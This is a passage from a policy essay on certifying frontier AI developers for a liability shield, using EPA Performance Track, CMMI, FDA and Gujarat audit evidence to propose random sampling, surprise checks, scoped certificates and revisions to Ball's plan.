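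Coglianese and Nash found little evidence that members did better than similar plants in their industries. Members released fewer toxic chemicals than the applicants the EPA turned away. But when they weighted the releases by the risk to nearby communities, members tended to pose greater risks than non-members. The risk comparison matters more than the comparison with industry averages, because a regulator that inspects some plants less often should choose the ones that pose less danger.

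Members of the EPA's Performance Track stood out mainly for valuing government recognition and engaging readily with their communities. An AI scheme that relied on published safety frameworks might similarly favour developers that are good at publicity. Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, published in The Regulatory Review, that Performance Track "never achieved any demonstrable success". Lisa Jackson, who closed it after becoming head of the EPA, had earlier called it window dressing.

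### What to sample and when to look again

Companies seeking CMMI ratings could put forward their best projects until 2018, when random sampling replaced that choice. Nobody has published figures showing whether the change exposed more weak projects, but it removed an obvious way to cheat.

An AI developer's equivalent of a project might be a model update, a training run or the response to a report of misuse. Suppose a developer releases 50 updates a year and skips its own safety tests on five of them. An appraiser who examines five updates at random has a 42% chance of picking at least one untested one. The chance rises to 69% with ten updates and 93% with twenty. A small random sample would often miss the problem, and a large one would take much more of the developer's and the appraiser's time. Major new models are too few and too important to sample, so appraisers should examine every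 one.

A certificate can also go out of date. CMMI ratings last three years, and Performance Track members had to reapply only every three years, though they filed annual reports. An AI developer may change its models or training methods several times in a year. A scheme could require a new appraisal when a model passes a preset capability threshold, or when the developer changes a process that the certificate relies on, such as how it monitors a model's reasoning.

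Reappraisal has to be quick, however. Manufacturers in the FDA's pilot waited nearly four months for an appraisal, and by METR's estimate the length of software tasks that AI models can complete doubles in less time than that. If every small update required a full appraisal, developers might delay security fixes while they waited. Minor updates could go through a short set of automated tests, with a random sample examined later.

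### What the certificate covers

CMMI 1.2 required disclosure of a rating's scope, but the disclosure helped only buyers who read it. Performance Track had a related weakness. The Center for Progressive Reform, a policy group, recounts Coglianese's criticism that a company with serious violations at one plant could still enrol a better one.

An AI certificate should list the models, versions, uses and risks that the appraisers examined, and anything the developer asked them to leave out. Disclosure might work better under a liability shield than it did under CMMI, because an injured person's lawyer would have a financial reason to check whether the certificate covered the model that caused the harm. The main drawback is that some details could help attackers, so the public statement could list the risks tested, and the test methods could go in a confidential annex for the regulator.

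Legislators also have to decide which duties a certified developer may skip. Appraisals could not replace all of the FDA's reviews of individual devices. By the same reasoning, a certified AI developer should still have to test each major model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. But it could reasonably stop describing the same staff training and version control in every submission.

Relief should never remove the information a regulator needs to decide whether a member still deserves relief. Performance Track broke this rule by reducing inspections and some reporting. An AI scheme should keep incident reports and access for outside testers compulsory for everyone. That makes membership less valuable, and the reward may be too small to matter. The EPA estimated that Performance Track's special treatment saved only about $1,350 per plant a year, and members ranked regulatory benefits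 last among twelve reasons for joining.

### Surprise checks and losing the benefit

The FDA's right to inspect participating device makers for cause is a sensible minimum, but it works only if the agency learns of a sign of trouble. Gujarat's back-checks did not depend on such a sign. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at one factory under the old rules also reported more accurately at other factories under those rules, which is tentative evidence that the checks changed behaviour beyond the factory where they took place.

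A 20% yearly chance of a surprise check would be too low for an industry with about five frontier developers. The regulator would make only one check a year on average, and each developer would have a 33% chance of going five years without one (0.8^5). The regulator should check every developer each year and choose the date and the tests at random. It would need permanent staff and secure access to models, and developers would have to tolerate some disruption.

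When a serious failure comes to light, the regulator has to be willing to withdraw the benefit. The EPA modelled Performance Track on a scheme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Coglianese and Nash cite government auditors who found that 12% of the OSHA scheme's member sites had at least one injury or illness rate above their industry's average. They also cite press investigations that counted 80 deaths in accidents at member sites since 2000 and found that OSHA seldom removed a member, even after extremely serious accidents.

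Expelling developers automatically after any incident would give them a reason to hide incidents. A better rule would suspend the benefit for new releases after a serious incident until investigators had established the cause. The developer would regain the benefit if it had reported promptly and followed its certified process, and would lose the benefit if it had concealed the incident or skipped the process. But a careful developer could still go without the benefit for months because of something it could not have prevented.

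### Rewriting a liability shield clause by clause

Ball's certification plan is a useful test because its terms are explicit. The design choices above would change all seven of its main terms.

| Term in Ball's plan | Revised term | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| The commission licenses private certifiers that are independent of industry | The commission also assigns certifiers at random for two or three years and pays them from a levy on developers | Clients choose lenient appraisers |
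| Developers opt in, and certifiers audit them once a year against the certifier's own published standards | Certifiers also assess each major model before release, sample updates at random, publish the scope and use a common minimum set of tests | Chosen samples, old ratings and unclear scope |
| Certified developers are safe from all tort claims over misuse by others | Courts presume that the developer took reasonable care, but only for the models and risks assessed | Process evidence replaces product evidence |
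| The commission periodically audits and relicenses certifiers | The commission also has another team repeat some of each certifier's tests every year, without warning | Nobody repeats the appraiser's work |
| Recklessness, deceit or gross negligence voids the protection | So does hiding a serious incident or departing from the certified process in a way that contributed to the harm | Companies stop following the process after they pass |
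| The certifier can withdraw protection for non-compliance | The commission can too, and it suspends protection for new releases after a serious incident | Members keep their status after serious failures |
| If a certifier loses its licence for negligence, all its clients lose protection | Another certifier reassesses those clients within 90 days, and their protection lapses if it cannot confirm the earlier result | One lax certifier approves several developers |

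The last change follows from the first. If the commission assigns the certifiers, developers can't avoid a lax one, so it would be unfair to punish them immediately for the commission's choice.

Random assignment would also remove much of the competition that Ball wanted. He hoped that rival certifiers would experiment with new methods and specialise, for example in models whose weights anyone can download. The commission could preserve some of that competition by assigning certifiers within each speciality and giving more work to those whose results held up when another team repeated their tests.

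The common minimum tests are probably the largest departure from Ball's plan. In Gujarat, the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places and in the same way as the auditors, so a difference between readings could point to a poor audit. If each AI certifier used only its own standards, two certifiers could reach different results without either having done poor work. But Ball did not want the commission to have broad power to make rules, because he feared political interference. A law could limit that power to choosing tests for the few harms the shield covers.

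Suppose that, in the case of the hospital shut down by AI-written malware, a certifier tests the model's safeguards in March, the developer releases a far more capable version in June without a new assessment, and the criminal uses that version. Ball's terms would normally still protect the developer, but under the revised terms the June version falls outside the certificate, so the hospital would need to prove only ordinary negligence.

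If the developer had obtained a new assessment in June, a court would presume that it had taken reasonable care. The hospital could still win with evidence to the contrary, such as records showing that the developer had ignored reports of the same attack.

### Whether developers would still join

Strict conditions could leave the scheme with few members. The EPA Office of Inspector General noted that larger incentives in voluntary programmes come with greater demands and scrutiny, so fewer firms take part. Coglianese and Nash call this the participation paradox. Ball also expected some developers to stay out if the shield became a presumption that victims could challenge.

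Some conditions would deter developers with weak safeguards but not those with sound ones. A shield is worth most to a developer that expects many claims, which is often the one with weaker safeguards. Suppose the shield would save a sound developer $20 million a year and an unsound one $40 million. If certification costs each of them $15 million, both will join. Now suppose a stricter scheme costs $18 million for the sound developer, which already does most of what appraisers check, and $50 million for the unsound one, which would have to build a real safety programme. Only the sound developer will join the stricter scheme.

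The stricter scheme works only if its added costs fall mainly on unsound developers. If it instead added $10 million of paperwork and delay for everyone, certification would cost each developer $25 million, and the sound developer would leave while the unsound one stayed. Legislators should therefore put whatever burden the industry will tolerate into repeatable tests and random samples, which are easier for a developer with good records, and keep forms and waiting times short.

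A strict scheme may still end up with only one or two members, even if they are the right ones. In that case a legislature could make assessment compulsory for the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act would, and reserve the presumption of reasonable care for those that did well. Audits were compulsory in the Gujarat reform, although about three in ten factories in each group still failed to submit one in a typical year.

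### Where the appraisers would come from

The shortage of appraisers who are both qualified and independent is harder to solve by changing the rules. Ball accepted that certifiers would need people from the AI industry, some of whom would have money invested in the companies they judged. He suggested limits on their investments and industry ties, which would reduce conflicts of interest but also shrink the pool of candidates.

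The scheme may need fairly few people. Suppose five developers each release four major models a year, and a second team repeats a fifth of the 20 assessments, for a total of 24. If a team of six specialists needs eight weeks for each assessment, it can complete six a year, so the scheme would need four teams, or 24 people. Sampling updates and investigating incidents would require more people. Even so, the main difficulty would be paying specialists enough to turn down jobs at the companies they assess.

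In Gujarat, the fixed fee covered the cost of honest work, and the colleges that checked the auditors did not compete with them for clients. AI has no comparable group of private checkers, and three certifiers that took turns checking one another could easily agree to be lenient. A government body such as CAISI could repeat the tests instead, if it had enough staff and protection from political pressure.

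A legislature could also start by limiting the presumption of reasonable care to harms for which a second team can already repeat the tests, such as help with writing malware. Ordinary liability would still apply to all other harms. The first appraisers would then need expertise in only a few subjects, and the scheme could expand as more people qualified.
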